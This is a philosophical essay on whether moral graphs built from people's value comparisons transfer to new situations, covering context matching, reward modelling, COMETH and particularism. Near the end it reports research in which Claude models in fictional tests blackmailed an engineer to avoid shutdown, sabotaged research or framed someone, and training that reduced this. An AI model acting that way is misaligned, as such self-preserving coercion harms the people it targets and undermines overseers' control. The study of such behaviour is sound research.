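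Default reasons may have a different problem. If McKeever and Ridge are right that an enabler is just the absence of a disabler, every reason needs some background conditions. We could describe pain as bad unless something cancels its badness, or as bad only when enabling conditions hold. Dancy needs a further argument that only the first description is correct. Without one, the supposed default may only reflect which cases we think of first. A moral graph would be especially open to this doubt because its builders choose the scenarios that participants see.

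If the edges have default status, a model should follow an edge unless it can identify something about the case that explains an exception. This rule is sensible when only one context applies. The distressed nurse is an exception to the distress edge because she understands her test results. But the rule doesn't settle the case of the woman who is in distress and must decide today, because her deadline could explain an exception to putting comfort first, and her distress could explain an exception to putting the facts first.

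## How a system matches a new situation to recorded contexts

A model has to recognise that the woman with the worrying test result is in distress before it can follow the distress edge or set it aside. Her message may not contain the word "distress", and the edge is labelled with only a short phrase. Transfer therefore requires the model to decide which recorded contexts a new situation falls under before it compares any values.

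### From a conversation to a card

Klingefjord and colleagues demonstrate this step in a conversation between one of the researchers and GPT-4. The researcher plays a parent whose son doesn't want to take his prescribed Ritalin. The boy hates how it makes him feel and is bored at school. Later the parent is overwhelmed because the teachers get angry when the boy can't sit still. This situation is new, since the parenting scenario in the case study was about homework.

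After each user message, GPT-4 writes context strings that describe the state of the conversation, and the system matches them to the strings on the graph's edges. GPT-4 then takes a winning card for the matching context, reasons in writing about which items on the card apply, and bases its reply on them. An overwhelmed parent can therefore get a different card from a parent who is asking about boredom.

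For comparison, the researchers had Claude 2.1, an Anthropic model, choose the most relevant principle from its constitution at each turn of the same conversation. It chose one about not seeming to offer medical advice, and later one about supporting "life, liberty, and personal security". The cards give more specific guidance than these principles. But a single conversation with one of the researchers shows only that the procedure can work, not how often GPT-4 picks the context that other people would pick.

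Klingefjord and colleagues do not specify how the system compares two strings. A common method is to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The cosine similarity of two embeddings *u* and *v* is *u·v* / (|*u*||*v*|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) uses this method to find the five past moderation decisions closest to a new message. For one of its datasets, the past decisions must also come from the same online community as the message, because someone judged beforehand that the community was relevant.

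### Where the moral judgement lies

The table separates what a moral graph contributes to each step from what a model or a person still has to judge.

| Step | What the graph contributes | What remains to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the situation in a context string | Nothing | Which aspects of the conversation matter morally |
| Match the string to an edge | The recorded phrases | Whether a phrase covers this case |
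| Retrieve the winning card | The comparisons and their ranking | Which card to use if several contexts match |
| Answer by the card | A list of things to attend to | What those things amount to here, and how to weigh them |
| Repeat after the next message | Nothing | Whether the situation has changed |

In its original design, the Meaning Alignment Institute suspected that existing models could already judge moral similarity well and that a small amount of human data would confirm this. It thought the only significant challenge was picking the wisest values within the matching part of the graph. Klingefjord and colleagues likewise report that language models are good at extracting contexts from a conversation, but they give no figures.

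A particularist would expect the opposite, because on that view moral judgement is mostly a matter of recognising which features matter in a particular case. A model that does this by itself uses the kind of implicit moral knowledge that Klingefjord and colleagues wanted the graph to replace because nobody could inspect it. Matching partly meets this objection, since people can read the strings the model writes and disagree with them.

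There is some evidence that added details easily sway models' moral judgments. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compares how often models choose to break a moral rule before and after a scenario gains a detail about consequences, emotions or relationships. Nearly all the models became more likely to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Some of these details may be good reasons to break it, so the shift is not necessarily a mistake. But if an emotional detail can change a model's judgment, it can probably also change which context the model matches to the situation.

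A language model also wrote the phrases on the edges. If a similar model later matches conversations to them, its matches may be consistent even where people would draw the line elsewhere. (Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality is Contextual*, learn contexts from people's judgements instead.)

### Two matches that disagree

The contexts in the invented example of the woman who is in distress and must decide today are close to those in the real graph, since the Meaning Alignment Institute's 2023 report gives "when the user is in distress" and "when the user has a decision to make" as examples of context strings.

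Suppose the model describes a patient's situation in one string, "When a frightened patient must choose a treatment by tonight". Its similarity might be 0.74 to the distress context and 0.72 to the deadline context. A system that takes the closest match would retrieve Comfort First. If the model had written "When a patient must choose a treatment by tonight and is frightened", the scores might have been reversed, and the system would have retrieved Plain Facts. Similarity measures only how alike two phrases are, so the wording would have decided whether comfort or facts should come first, a moral question that no participant had answered.

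Suppose instead that the model writes two strings, and both match perfectly. Klingefjord and colleagues write of fetching the best "value(s)" for a conversation's contexts, so their design seems to allow this. The model would receive both Comfort First and Plain Facts with no order between them, so it would be no better off than with unranked cards.

They argue that different branches of the graph don't compete, because contexts change during a conversation. Their example is a user who asks for advice on a tough question and later starts to panic, when another value may apply. This approach works well when one context follows another. It might even help the woman, since a comforting reply could calm her, and the next context string would then include only her deadline. But somebody has to choose the comforting reply first, and if the clinic closes in ten minutes, there may be no time for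 a second one. A hedged principle could settle the case by making the choice depend on whether she can take in a number, but only if someone had recorded why each ranking holds.

### Other ways in which matching fails

A system that searches for the nearest recorded context will always find one, however distant it is. Klingefjord and colleagues point out that AI systems already face situations no human has faced, such as talking with hundreds of millions of people or deciding what billions of people should pay attention to. A system that orders a social media feed would find a nearest context even in a graph built from three questions to a chatbot. The builders can set a minimum similarity below which the system reports no match, but they would then need to decide what it should do in that case. They would also need evidence about where to set the minimum, because the text of a context can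 be fairly similar to the new situation and still be irrelevant.

"When someone needs help to leave a partner" and "When someone needs help to stop a partner leaving" share most of their words, but a value suited to the first could be dangerous in the second, where the user may be controlling or violent. A system can also miss a relevant context because the expected words are absent. A person in despair may write a flat, factual question about doses of a medicine, and a model that relies on emotional language to detect distress would miss it.

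Even a perfect match doesn't help if the context's arrows form a loop. PageRank scores the values in a simple loop equally, so none ranks first. Klingefjord and colleagues offer no solution within the graph and suggest separate personalised models or a vote. If the builders delete the loop's arrows, as they did in the case study, the graph no longer shows that people disagreed in that context.

Klingefjord and colleagues observe that the ideal role of an AI system in therapy may differ from that of a human therapist. The Comfort First card includes ways of making someone feel less alone, which a friend might do by staying with the woman for the evening. But a chatbot that kept her company every evening might leave her more isolated. Better matching wouldn't help here, because the system has already matched the context correctly. Participants would have to consider who gives the advice as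 well as who receives it.

### Training a model to do the matching

Retrieval supplies a values card for each new situation without changing the model. Klingefjord and colleagues also propose two ways to train a model on the graph so that it learns to answer according to the right value. One is to rate possible answers by how well they follow the winning card.

The alternative uses the whole order of values. Someone generates an answer for every value that applies in a context, and a reward model, which scores answers so that developers can train a chatbot on the scores, learns to prefer answers based on higher-ranking values. The chatbot would learn that an answer based on curiosity is better than one based on discipline, even in a context where some other value beats both. But participants compared values, not answers, so this training would count a clumsy answer based on curiosity as better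 than an excellent one based on discipline.

Overlapping contexts cause trouble here too. Developers usually fit a reward model so that the probability of preferring answer *a* to answer *b* is 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))), where *r* is the score. Suppose the training data for the woman's message include 30 pairs in which the comforting answer wins, because of the distress edge, and 10 in which the factual answer wins, because of the deadline edge. If nothing else affects the scores, the best fit gives the comforting answer a 75% chance of winning, and training would push the chatbot towards comfort. But the 75% reflects how many pairs someone generated for each context, since nobody voted on the two contexts together.

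Training can also make matching harder to inspect. A trained chatbot can answer without writing down a context. In the Meaning Alignment Institute's original plan, a reward model predicts whether an answer expresses a wise value, whether that value was an appropriate choice from the graph, and whether the answer carries it out well. A low score alone would not reveal which of these had gone wrong. Similarly, *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) concludes that nobody can fully predict how a model trained on a collection of decided cases will extend those decisions to a new case.

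These proposals have since received little testing. In *Wise AI*, a funding proposal for the training work, Klingefjord wrote that experiments with retrieval had led the team to expect a model with a better sense of its moral situation. He warned that a graph might have to be larger than the team anticipated to improve meaningfully on existing methods. His final report on the grant contains no results.

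The closest thing to a trained version is the Meaning Alignment Institute's *WiseLLama-8B*, a small open model from 2024. The developers created its training data by prompting a language model in steps to reason about a user's situation, identify what deserved attention, and produce an answer. The trained model labels passages of its replies with the situation and the consideration behind them. In one example, a passage about extreme sports is labeled "forbidden thrills". These labels show users how the model has classified the situation, so they can object if it is wrong. But the training conversations were synthetic, so the model does not show whether participants' comparisons carry over to new cases.

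### What the 38% result measures

The case study contains one direct test of transfer, though it tests cards rather than edges. Klingefjord and colleagues showed participants cards from the scenario they had chosen, mixed with cards from the other two scenarios, and asked which values would be wise to apply in the chosen scenario. Participants selected 38.2% of the cards they saw from their own scenario and 38.3% of those from other scenarios. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that if the cards did not generalise, people would have selected only those from their own scenario.

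This is good evidence that a card can make sense outside the conversation it came from, but much weaker evidence that cards in general transfer, because of how the system chose which cards to show. It took the 12 cards with the highest rate of votes and the 12 newest, ranked them by similarity to the participant's own card, and showed the top six. A card from another scenario was therefore likely to appear only if it resembled a value the participant had just put forward for the current one.

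If only one in ten cards from the parenting scenario suits the abortion question, and those cards are also the ones that resemble what people said about abortion, the system will mostly show those. Participants may then select them as often as cards from the abortion scenario, even though most parenting cards would not suit the question. Drawing cards at random from each scenario would have been a better test of whether cards from one scenario suit another.

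The three scenarios also provide little variety for testing whether cards transfer. In all three, a single user asked a chatbot a question, and two of the questions sought personal advice. A card about helping a girl think through an abortion may suit a worried parent's question but not one about the weapons at the Capitol riot. The combined figure does not show which cards transferred between which scenarios.

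The two percentages are also less precise than they look. If all 500 participants saw six cards each, and half the cards came from their own scenario, the margin of error on the difference would be about 3.5 percentage points.

A bigger limitation is that participants did not compare the cards or consider a named context. They could have selected both Comfort First and Plain Facts as wise for a new scenario even if they disagreed with the recorded edge about which was wiser. The result therefore does not show whether the graph's edges hold or reverse in the new scenario.

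### Recording the reasons

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes better generalisation one of three requirements for "thick models of value", which are structured representations of values, in contrast to preference rankings and free text. The other two requirements are to distinguish values from signals such as addiction and to represent values that people share. All three designers of the moral graph are among the paper's authors.

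They argue that a model can guide decisions in new situations if it includes the justifications behind values. A preference ranking records that someone puts honesty first, but not that they do so because honesty enables trust. A system given that reason could check whether trust was at stake in the new case.

Recording the reason for an edge would help with matching. If the recorded reason for the distress edge were that frightened people can't take facts in, a system could recognise the distressed nurse as an exception.

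The moral graph's stored edges don't include justifications, so part of the complaint about preferences applies to the graph too. Its contexts are also free text, which Edelman and colleagues criticise. In their example, a student asks a system told to "be helpful" for the answers to a take-home exam, and the system might supply them, refuse, or explain the concepts. They add that knowing how a system behaves under principles A and B is not enough to predict what it will do under A, B and C. Similarly, knowing how a system behaves under a distress edge and under a deadline edge is not enough to predict what it will do for someone who is both distressed and facing a deadline.

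Edelman and colleagues use the moral graph as their case study. The main result they cite is that most participants found the process and its output fair, which is not evidence about how the graph applies to new situations. They also cite research in which artificial agents learn norms from others' behaviour, and models that work out which norms people would agree to. They do not report a test of whether the same values transfer better with justifications than without them.

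*Full-Stack Alignment* describes thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. Its open questions include whether values elicited this way can reliably guide an AI agent, and how well language models stick to values across contexts. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Introducing Full-Stack Alignment* calls the work a position paper, and the paper's claim about justifications is best read as a hypothesis.

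### A test of whether rankings carry over

The Meaning Alignment Institute suggested in 2023 that models could look for suitable values in new situations, and that researchers could compare the models' performance with people's. Researchers could start from this idea to test the edges of a moral graph. They would stop adding to the graph, write scenarios that weren't used to build it, and recruit new participants.

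One group would read each scenario and say which of the recorded contexts apply, if any. Another group would see two cards connected by an edge and say which is wiser in that scenario. The researchers would pick the edges at random from those whose contexts apply, and would either leave out the persuasive stories or write an equally good one for each direction. The system would also do both tasks.

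Testing whether the system identifies the right context separately from whether the recorded ranking holds there would show where transfer fails. If the system identifies the right context 90% of the time, and the recorded ranking holds in 80% of those cases, it will match the right context and get the right ranking from it only 72% of the time. Better matching could raise the 90%, but the 80% depends on how many exceptions the graph's edges have.

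The scenarios should include some that clearly fit one context, some that fit two contexts with opposite edges, and some near misses. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes a technique that researchers could use for the near misses. An expert names a relevant dimension, such as a user's age, and a language model writes versions of a case that differ along it. For example, the woman might be able to follow the numbers in one version of her case and be too panicked to read them in another.

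The researchers would also need baselines, such as the same model run without the graph and run with the context labels shuffled among the edges. If the model does as well with shuffled labels, the contexts aren't helping. The shuffled run would be informative only if the graph contained reversals, since shuffling makes little difference when most pairs of values have the same ranking in every context.

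This test, like the tests for holism, would need more votes per comparison than the case study had. If 60% of the population think one value is wiser, there is a 97% chance that most people in a random group of 100 will agree.

The same test could check the claim about justifications. Researchers would give one copy of the model only the edges, and another copy the edges plus reasons that participants had endorsed. The near misses would matter most, because they keep the wording of the context but remove the reason for the ranking.

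## Whether success in new cases requires underlying principles

A system built on a moral graph might pass the test described above and rank comfort and facts as most people do in hundreds of cases that nobody voted on. A generalist could say that this would be impossible without moral principles behind the votes. Philosophers have argued for this view in two ways, based on how people learn moral words and on how reliable a good judge can be.

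### Learning a moral word from examples

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, start with an example in which plain facts about an act change what we think of it. We hear that someone broke a promise and think the act wrong. We change our minds when we learn that they had to break it to save a life, then return to our original verdict when we learn that many more people died as a result.

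People learn to judge acts right or wrong from a limited number of examples, and can then judge acts unlike any of those examples. These new judgments aren't guesses, and they can be mistaken. Jackson, Pettit and Smith conclude that the examples must share a pattern, which people pick up and apply to new acts. They think the pattern must be in the non-moral facts about the acts.

Suppose ten yes-or-no facts describe every situation in which an adviser must choose between a comforting reply and a factual one. That gives 1,024 possible cases, and the adviser has learned the right reply in 1,000 of them. If any combination of verdicts were possible, those 1,000 would not help with the other 24, because for each remaining case, exactly half of the combinations that fit the known verdicts favor the comforting reply. An adviser who does better than a coin toss on the 24 must be relying on some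 regularity.

The argument threatens the view, which many particularists take from McDowell, that moral concepts are "shapeless". This means that the acts a moral word covers need have nothing in common that can be described in non-moral terms. Jackson, Pettit and Smith object that this violates the platitude that words apply to things because of how those things are. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu 2012) offers a limited defence of shapelessness against this objection. The platitude seems weaker than the argument needs, since two acts may each be cruel because of their own features without being alike in any other way.

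Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, give two examples that a defender of shapelessness might cite. One person throws a child out of his own birthday party, and another hides their cannabis use from their mother. The dataset labels both as subversion of authority, though their descriptions have almost nothing in common. Liu and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, to sort situations into such categories. It did much worse on new situations than on those in its training set, and increasing that set from 1,000 examples to 210,000 hardly helped. On an ordinary task, telling positive from negative statements, more examples brought it close to perfect. They argue that a model handles an unseen moral situation well only if it has learned from very similar ones.

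The result is only weak evidence that no underlying principle exists. BERT is a small model by current standards, and a better learner might detect what connects the party and the cannabis. If the people who labelled the data disagreed with one another, no learner could have reached 100%.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the debate distinguishes two versions of shapelessness. The modest version is only that the meaning of a word like "cruel" doesn't include a description of cruel acts in non-moral terms. Someone who already knew which acts were cruel might still discover such a description. The strong version is that no such description exists, which reflection on moral concepts alone couldn't establish. Only the strong version conflicts with the claim that learners follow a descriptive pattern.

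### Patterns without principles

Even if Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right that there must be a pattern, it may not be a principle. In the example with 1,024 cases, the pattern could be that cases differing in a single fact usually have the same verdict. An adviser could then copy the verdict from the most similar known case and be right, say, nine times out of ten. But this regularity doesn't identify anything that makes a reply right, so it fails Väyrynen's condition that a principle must explain. Particularists can accept the regularity, since they expect old cases to be instructive.

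Jackson, Pettit and Smith could answer that someone who understands the word "right" also judges many of the exceptions correctly, so the exceptions must have a pattern too. That seems fair for exceptions that competent people agree about, but it is less convincing for hard cases, where people who understand the word often disagree.

Particularists have also pointed to neural networks, which learn to sort cases from examples without anyone giving them a rule. But the comparison also helps their opponents, because a trained network is a long list of numbers and a procedure for turning a description into a verdict. If a network gave the right verdict in every possible case, there would be a finite formula for morality, though nobody could read it as an explanation of why anything is right. However, testers can check only finitely many cases, and some finite formula fits any finite set of verdicts,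 even if it just lists them, so passing the tests would not show that a formula covers every case.

Some generalists accept principles that nobody can state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrates this with a version of T. M. Scanlon's theory, on which an act is wrong if it violates principles for everyone's conduct that no one could reasonably reject. If that is what "wrong" means, anyone who calls an act wrong is committed to the existence of such principles, but they may not know what the principles are and perhaps could never find out. If this kind of generalism were true, a system could succeed in new cases while its builders had no principle to write down and check, which would leave them in much the same practical position as a particularist.

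### What a reliable judge must know

McKeever and Ridge accept that reasons are holistic, and base their argument on what reliable judgment in new cases requires. A judge who gets new cases right has to notice whatever stops a consideration from counting, such as the woman's panic. If there were endlessly many such defeaters and they followed no order, someone who kept getting new cases right would just be lucky. McKeever and Ridge conclude that finitely many considerations can be reasons, and that finitely many enablers and defeaters affect them in regular ways.

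According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, McKeever and Ridge argue that knowing the verdict in one case presupposes only default principles, which hold other things being equal. They define practical wisdom as the ability to reach moral knowledge reliably across the full range of new circumstances, and argue that it requires at least an implicit grasp of a complete set of exceptionless principles.

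Schroeder resists both stages of McKeever and Ridge's argument. People regularly gain knowledge in other areas without relying on principles. For instance, someone can tell that a friend is annoyed by a story told at the friend's expense, though few of us could state a principle about annoyance. Schroeder also thinks McKeever and Ridge assume too much practical wisdom. If wise people are reliable only in the cases that people tend to meet, something less than exceptionless principles could explain their success.

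Väyrynen thinks a good account of hedged principles is enough. Others doubt the view of knowledge behind the argument. Thomas says the argument may assume that a person must be able to rule out every possible defeater to know that an act is right. We don't usually demand this. I can know that the milk is fresh without having ruled out that someone swapped the carton.

Critics also often complain that generalists rely on an outdated theory of explanation, on which explaining something means deducing it from a general law. Generalists can reply that a principle need not be a premise in anyone's reasoning. Someone who infers "the clinic is closed" from "it is Sunday" and "if it is Sunday, the clinic is closed" grasps the inference rule *modus ponens* but doesn't use it as a third premise. A wise adviser might grasp moral principles in a similar way. An AI system might too, and then its failure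 to mention a principle wouldn't show that it lacked one.

The demand for unlimited reliability seems to me the weakest part of the argument. We know of no one who is reliable in every possible circumstance, and moral graphs don't require such a person. If wisdom is an ideal that no one reaches, what it presupposes need not be true of the actual judgements that go into a graph. The objection has less force against the earlier stage of the argument, because even modest reliability in new cases would be surprising if reasons followed no order. But that stage supports only default principles, which are close to the default reasons that Dancy accepts.

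### Perception, skill and unfamiliar cases

Particularists need their own explanation of why some people judge new cases well. One explanation, from McDowell, is that a wise person has learned through experience and upbringing to see situations in a certain way. Such a person can just see that a frightened friend needs company more than statistics. This explains why there are moral novices and experts, but it doesn't establish particularism, since Robert Audi defends a perceptual model without being a particularist.

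Perception doesn't easily explain how people judge new cases correctly. We can often tell that keeping a secret would be right before we keep it, and sometimes what would be right in a case that never happens, but nobody can perceive an act that hasn't taken place. Voters in the moral graph study were in the same position, since they read about an invented narrator. Generalists therefore argue that the perceptual model relies on knowledge of which facts make acts right, and that this knowledge doesn't come from experience.

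Dancy accepts that basic moral knowledge is of this kind but denies that it is general. He thinks people know that a particular fact is a reason for a particular act in a particular case. Such truths are contingent, since the odds might not have been a reason to speak if the woman had been more frightened. Dancy therefore has to say that we can know contingent truths without learning them from experience. McKeever and Ridge find this hard to accept, and some particularists try to avoid the claim.

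In *Particularism, Perception and Judgement*, Benedict Smith warns that if moral knowledge works like perception, and a reason can count for an action in one case and against it in another, we might imagine that the moral character of each case is simply given to us, independently of anything else we know. He calls this the "Myth of the Moral Given". Some particularists avoid it by making judgement central instead of perception, an alternative Smith examines critically.

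Dancy has also described moral wisdom as a skill, a "contentless ability" to tell what matters when it matters. This leaves a lot unexplained, and many particularists want to say more. People can ride a bicycle without being able to state the principles involved, but a wise person gives reasons and draws conclusions, which cycling doesn't require. Another suggestion, drawn from Wittgenstein's work on following rules, is that no rule can tell us how to apply every rule, so competence with any concept, including moral ones, must go beyond rules. But this would be just as true of arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry remarks that Kantians would have little to worry about if the categorical imperative turned out to be as secure as *modus ponens*.

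Leibowitz's version of the skill account is more useful for thinking about AI systems. On this account, moral wisdom covers a wide range of cases but can fail in utterly novel ones. A good adviser may have no idea what to do in a situation unlike any that people have faced, but that doesn't mean the adviser lacked wisdom before. This difference from McKeever and Ridge's view matters in practice. If one conversation in a thousand is utterly novel and a system has a hundred million conversations, its skill could fail in 100,000 of them. A system that had learned exceptionless principles could handle those too.

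Any experiment on this question faces a complication, because both sides are arguing about how people acquire their most basic moral knowledge, setting aside knowledge that depends on other moral knowledge. Suppose every member of the Diogenes Society I have met is honest. I can infer that Walter, another member, is probably honest too, without any special insight into honesty. An AI system that predicts people's verdicts from their earlier verdicts may be making the same kind of inference. Its success would then depend on people's moral knowledge and would not show how they acquired it.

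### Predicting verdicts from features

Morlat and colleagues built a system called COMETH that predicts people's judgements of short scenarios. The study used 300 scenarios, 50 for each of six actions: euthanasia, killing to protect someone, lying to support someone, lying out of self-interest, stealing and taking part in an illegal protest. Each of the 101 participants read 50 scenarios and chose whether to blame the person, support them or stay neutral. About 17 people judged each scenario.

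COMETH then forms "contexts" by grouping scenarios of the same action that people judged alike. Let *p*(*r*) be the share of people who gave response *r* to a new scenario, and *q*(*r*) the share in an existing context. The system computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly *q* describes *p*:

D(*p*, *q*) = Σ *p*(*r*) log (*p*(*r*) / *q*(*r*))

A scenario joins the context with the most similar distribution of judgments if the divergence between the two is below 0.12. Otherwise it starts a new context. In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn late at night. About 18% of people blamed the farmer, 24% were neutral and 59% supported him. The shares in the nearest context are 8%, 33% and 59%, which gives a divergence of about 0.06, so the scenario joins that context. The system also merges contexts that become nearly identical.

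A context in a moral graph describes a type of situation, whereas a COMETH context is a group of scenarios that people judged alike. The grouping by itself doesn't show where a new scenario belongs. A language model therefore lists five features typical of each context, such as "urgent need" or "food for family" for thefts, and marks which scenarios have them. COMETH learns a weight for each feature, uses the weighted features to place a scenario in a context, and predicts the most common response in that context.

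Morlat and colleagues report that these predictions matched the majority judgement about 60% of the time, against about 30% when they asked a language model for its verdict. Guessing at random among three responses would get 33%. They don't report the accuracy of always giving the most common response for an action, but their other figures imply a minimum. With 50 scenarios and three responses, the most common response must be right for at least 17, or 34%. The minimum is higher for three of the actions. For example, an alternative method sorted the 50 protests into two groups, and 48 matched the usual response in their group. Two responses therefore cover 48 protests, so the more common one is right for at least 24, or 48%.

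The 30% figure also reflects malformed answers, because the smaller models often failed to give one of the three permitted answers. Direct prompting averages about 44% in the detailed results, and subtracting the malformed answers lowers this to about 30%. The largest model, Qwen 80B, made no such errors, so its results give the fairest comparison. The table averages them over the different prompts.

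| Action | Qwen asked directly | Qwen with COMETH | Always the most common response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euthanasia | 15% | 67% | at least 48% |
| Killing to protect | 54% | 91% | at least 34% |
| Stealing | 34% | 79% | at least 42% |
| Illegal protest | 62% | 54% | at least 48% |
| Lying to support | 59% | 35% | at least 34% |
| Lying out of self-interest | 44% | 31% | at least 34% |
| Average | 45% | 59% | at least 40% |

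COMETH does much better than direct prompting on euthanasia, killing and stealing, but worse on protests and both kinds of lying. On lying, it does about as well as guessing without reading the scenarios. The comparison also favours COMETH because it learns from participants' judgements, while the directly prompted model saw none.

To test the weights, Morlat and colleagues trained on 48 of the 50 scenarios for an action, tested on the other two, and repeated this 25 times. But the contexts and features seem to come from all 50 scenarios, including the two under test. One feature for stealing, "toys from peers", seems to describe a single scenario. The language model may have proposed some features because of the same cases that COMETH later had to predict.

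A further experiment partly avoids this problem. The researchers replaced the language model's features with ones they had assigned by hand while writing the scenarios and before anyone judged them. The average was again 59%. The figure was 94% for protests and 90% for euthanasia, but only 32% for lying to support someone and 20% for lying out of self-interest.

This gives generalists some encouragement. For several actions, a short list of weighted features predicted what most people thought of scenarios that weren't used to set the weights, which would be unlikely if people's judgements had no regularity. But the features aren't principles. One feature that applies to the farmer is "rural barn", and no one thinks that a nearby barn makes shooting people more acceptable. Such features predict the verdict only because they tend to occur with something that matters, such as an armed attacker.

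The failures on lying aren't evidence for particularism either, because the features may have been badly chosen. There could be a principle about lying that depends, for example, on whether the other person would want to know the truth. If the features don't include that, no choice of weights would recover the principle.

### Agreeing about cases and agreeing about changes

A system can agree with people about many cases for the wrong reasons, because different patterns can fit the same verdicts. Changing one fact in a case can show which pattern the system follows. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, published in March 2026, tested 22 language models this way, adding details about consequences, emotions or relationships to 302 dilemmas. In one dilemma, a gang has taken hostages and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. In the relational version, the hostages are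 your family.

New details typically shifted models 5 to 15 percentage points towards breaking a moral rule, and the shifts were about as large in models that usually kept to the rules as in those that often broke them. A model's verdicts on the original cases therefore gave little indication of how much a new detail would change them.

In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, new details about relationships shifted people's verdicts most, by about 12 points, followed by emotions at 10 or 11 and consequences at 8. Most models responded more to consequences than to the other two. Models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily change their verdicts where people did. GPT-4o-Mini agreed with people on 65% of the original dilemmas, and OpenHermes, a small open model, on only 35%. Yet OpenHermes's shifts followed people's more closely than GPT-4o-Mini's did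 when the new detail concerned consequences or emotions.

To measure this, the study calculated the correlation between a model's shifts and people's shifts across the dilemmas. With 20 dilemmas, a correlation must reach about 0.45 to be unlikely to arise by chance. Of the 18 correlations the study reports for the best-matching model from each provider, only three reach that level. The human shifts are also noisy. If the survey divided people evenly among the four versions, about 33 judged each one, and the shift for a single dilemma has a standard error of up to 12 points, as large as the average shift. Even a model that responded exactly as the public does could therefore have scored poorly. The data show that a model can agree with people on the original cases without agreeing on the changes, but they can't show how often this happens.

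A system and a group of voters can reach the same verdicts without sharing the same principles. Suppose both put comfort first for 50 people in distress. The voters might do so because frightened people can't take in facts, and the system because the messages contain emotional words. They would then disagree about a nurse who is distressed but understands her results, because the system would still put comfort first and the voters would not. Jackson, Pettit and Smith may be right that every successful learner picks up some pattern, but it need not be the one people use.

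The study also found a pattern inside one model, Llama-3.1-8B. For each pair of dilemmas, the researchers subtracted the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while reading) for the original from those for the altered version. They averaged the differences, giving more weight to dilemmas where the new detail had changed the model's verdict. Adding this average to the activations made the model more sensitive to that kind of detail, and subtracting it could cancel the effect. This worked on 32 dilemmas that they had left out of the calculation. So the model has something general that carries over to new cases, in the form of a list of numbers. The list describes how the model reacts to families or suffering, but doesn't establish whether it should react that way.

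### Training on examples and training on reasons

If success in new cases depends on grasping reasons, a model should handle new cases better when its training includes reasons. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence. Anthropic had found that its Claude models sometimes behaved badly in fictional tests, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different material and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

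| Added training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with the AI also reasoning about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

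Ten thousand examples of good behaviour in situations very like the tests made surprisingly little difference. Examples that included reasons worked far better. Examples of the AI advising a user who faced a dilemma were even more effective for the amount of data, although they were less like the tests because the AI did not face the dilemma itself.

The researchers also checked whether the improvements carried over to a separate automated audit, which looks for many kinds of bad behaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests didn't reduce misbehaviour in the audit, while the model trained on advice did best overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included test-like dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

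In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, together with stories about AIs that behave well. The model's rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. In a related experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

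These results bear on the hypothesis of Edelman and colleagues that a record of values transfers better if it includes justifications. They suggest that reasons help, at least in training, but they don't isolate the effect of the reasons. To produce the advice, Claude wrote a reply and then rewrote it to fit the constitution more closely. Without the rewriting step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. The rewriting may have improved the reasons, the advice itself, or both. A cleaner experiment would change only the reasons given for the advice.

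The results also don't show that the model learned moral principles, or that it needed to. Particularists give reasons too, and an adviser can explain why this user shouldn't deceive this employer without claiming that the same consideration counts everywhere. The constitution documents are more general. Kutasov and colleagues have the impression that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than examples alone, and that doing both works best, though "principles" in their experiments covers explanations and descriptions of character as well as rules. A particularist could also point to their finding that varied training helps, since on the skill model people become wise through wide experience.

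The tests also pose easier moral questions than the cases a moral graph is for. Nearly everyone agrees that an AI shouldn't blackmail an engineer. A model could pass by learning that one lesson firmly, but the lesson wouldn't help it decide whether to comfort the woman or tell her the odds.

Seven months later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gave a less hopeful assessment from another Anthropic team, which studies what happens inside models. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier results, in which some training carried over and some did not. "Often" is a judgement from experience, not a measured rate. Poor transfer is not evidence against moral principles, because training can fail to teach a principle that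 exists.

Lindsey also reports that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. This makes it harder to tell whether a model that can state a principle also relies on it. Kutasov and colleagues saw a hint of this difficulty when they asked their trained models about values and got different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think".

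## Whether an AI system should act on principles drawn from the graph

Someone who thinks there are no true moral principles can still want an AI system to follow some. They would reject principles as standards but keep them as guides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the debate calls this position consistent but reports no known defenders. Many consequentialists separate the two roles differently. They keep their basic principle as a standard but advise against deciding by it, because people can't work out all the consequences of an act in time. R. M. Hare therefore recommended simpler principles for everyday "intuitive" thinking.

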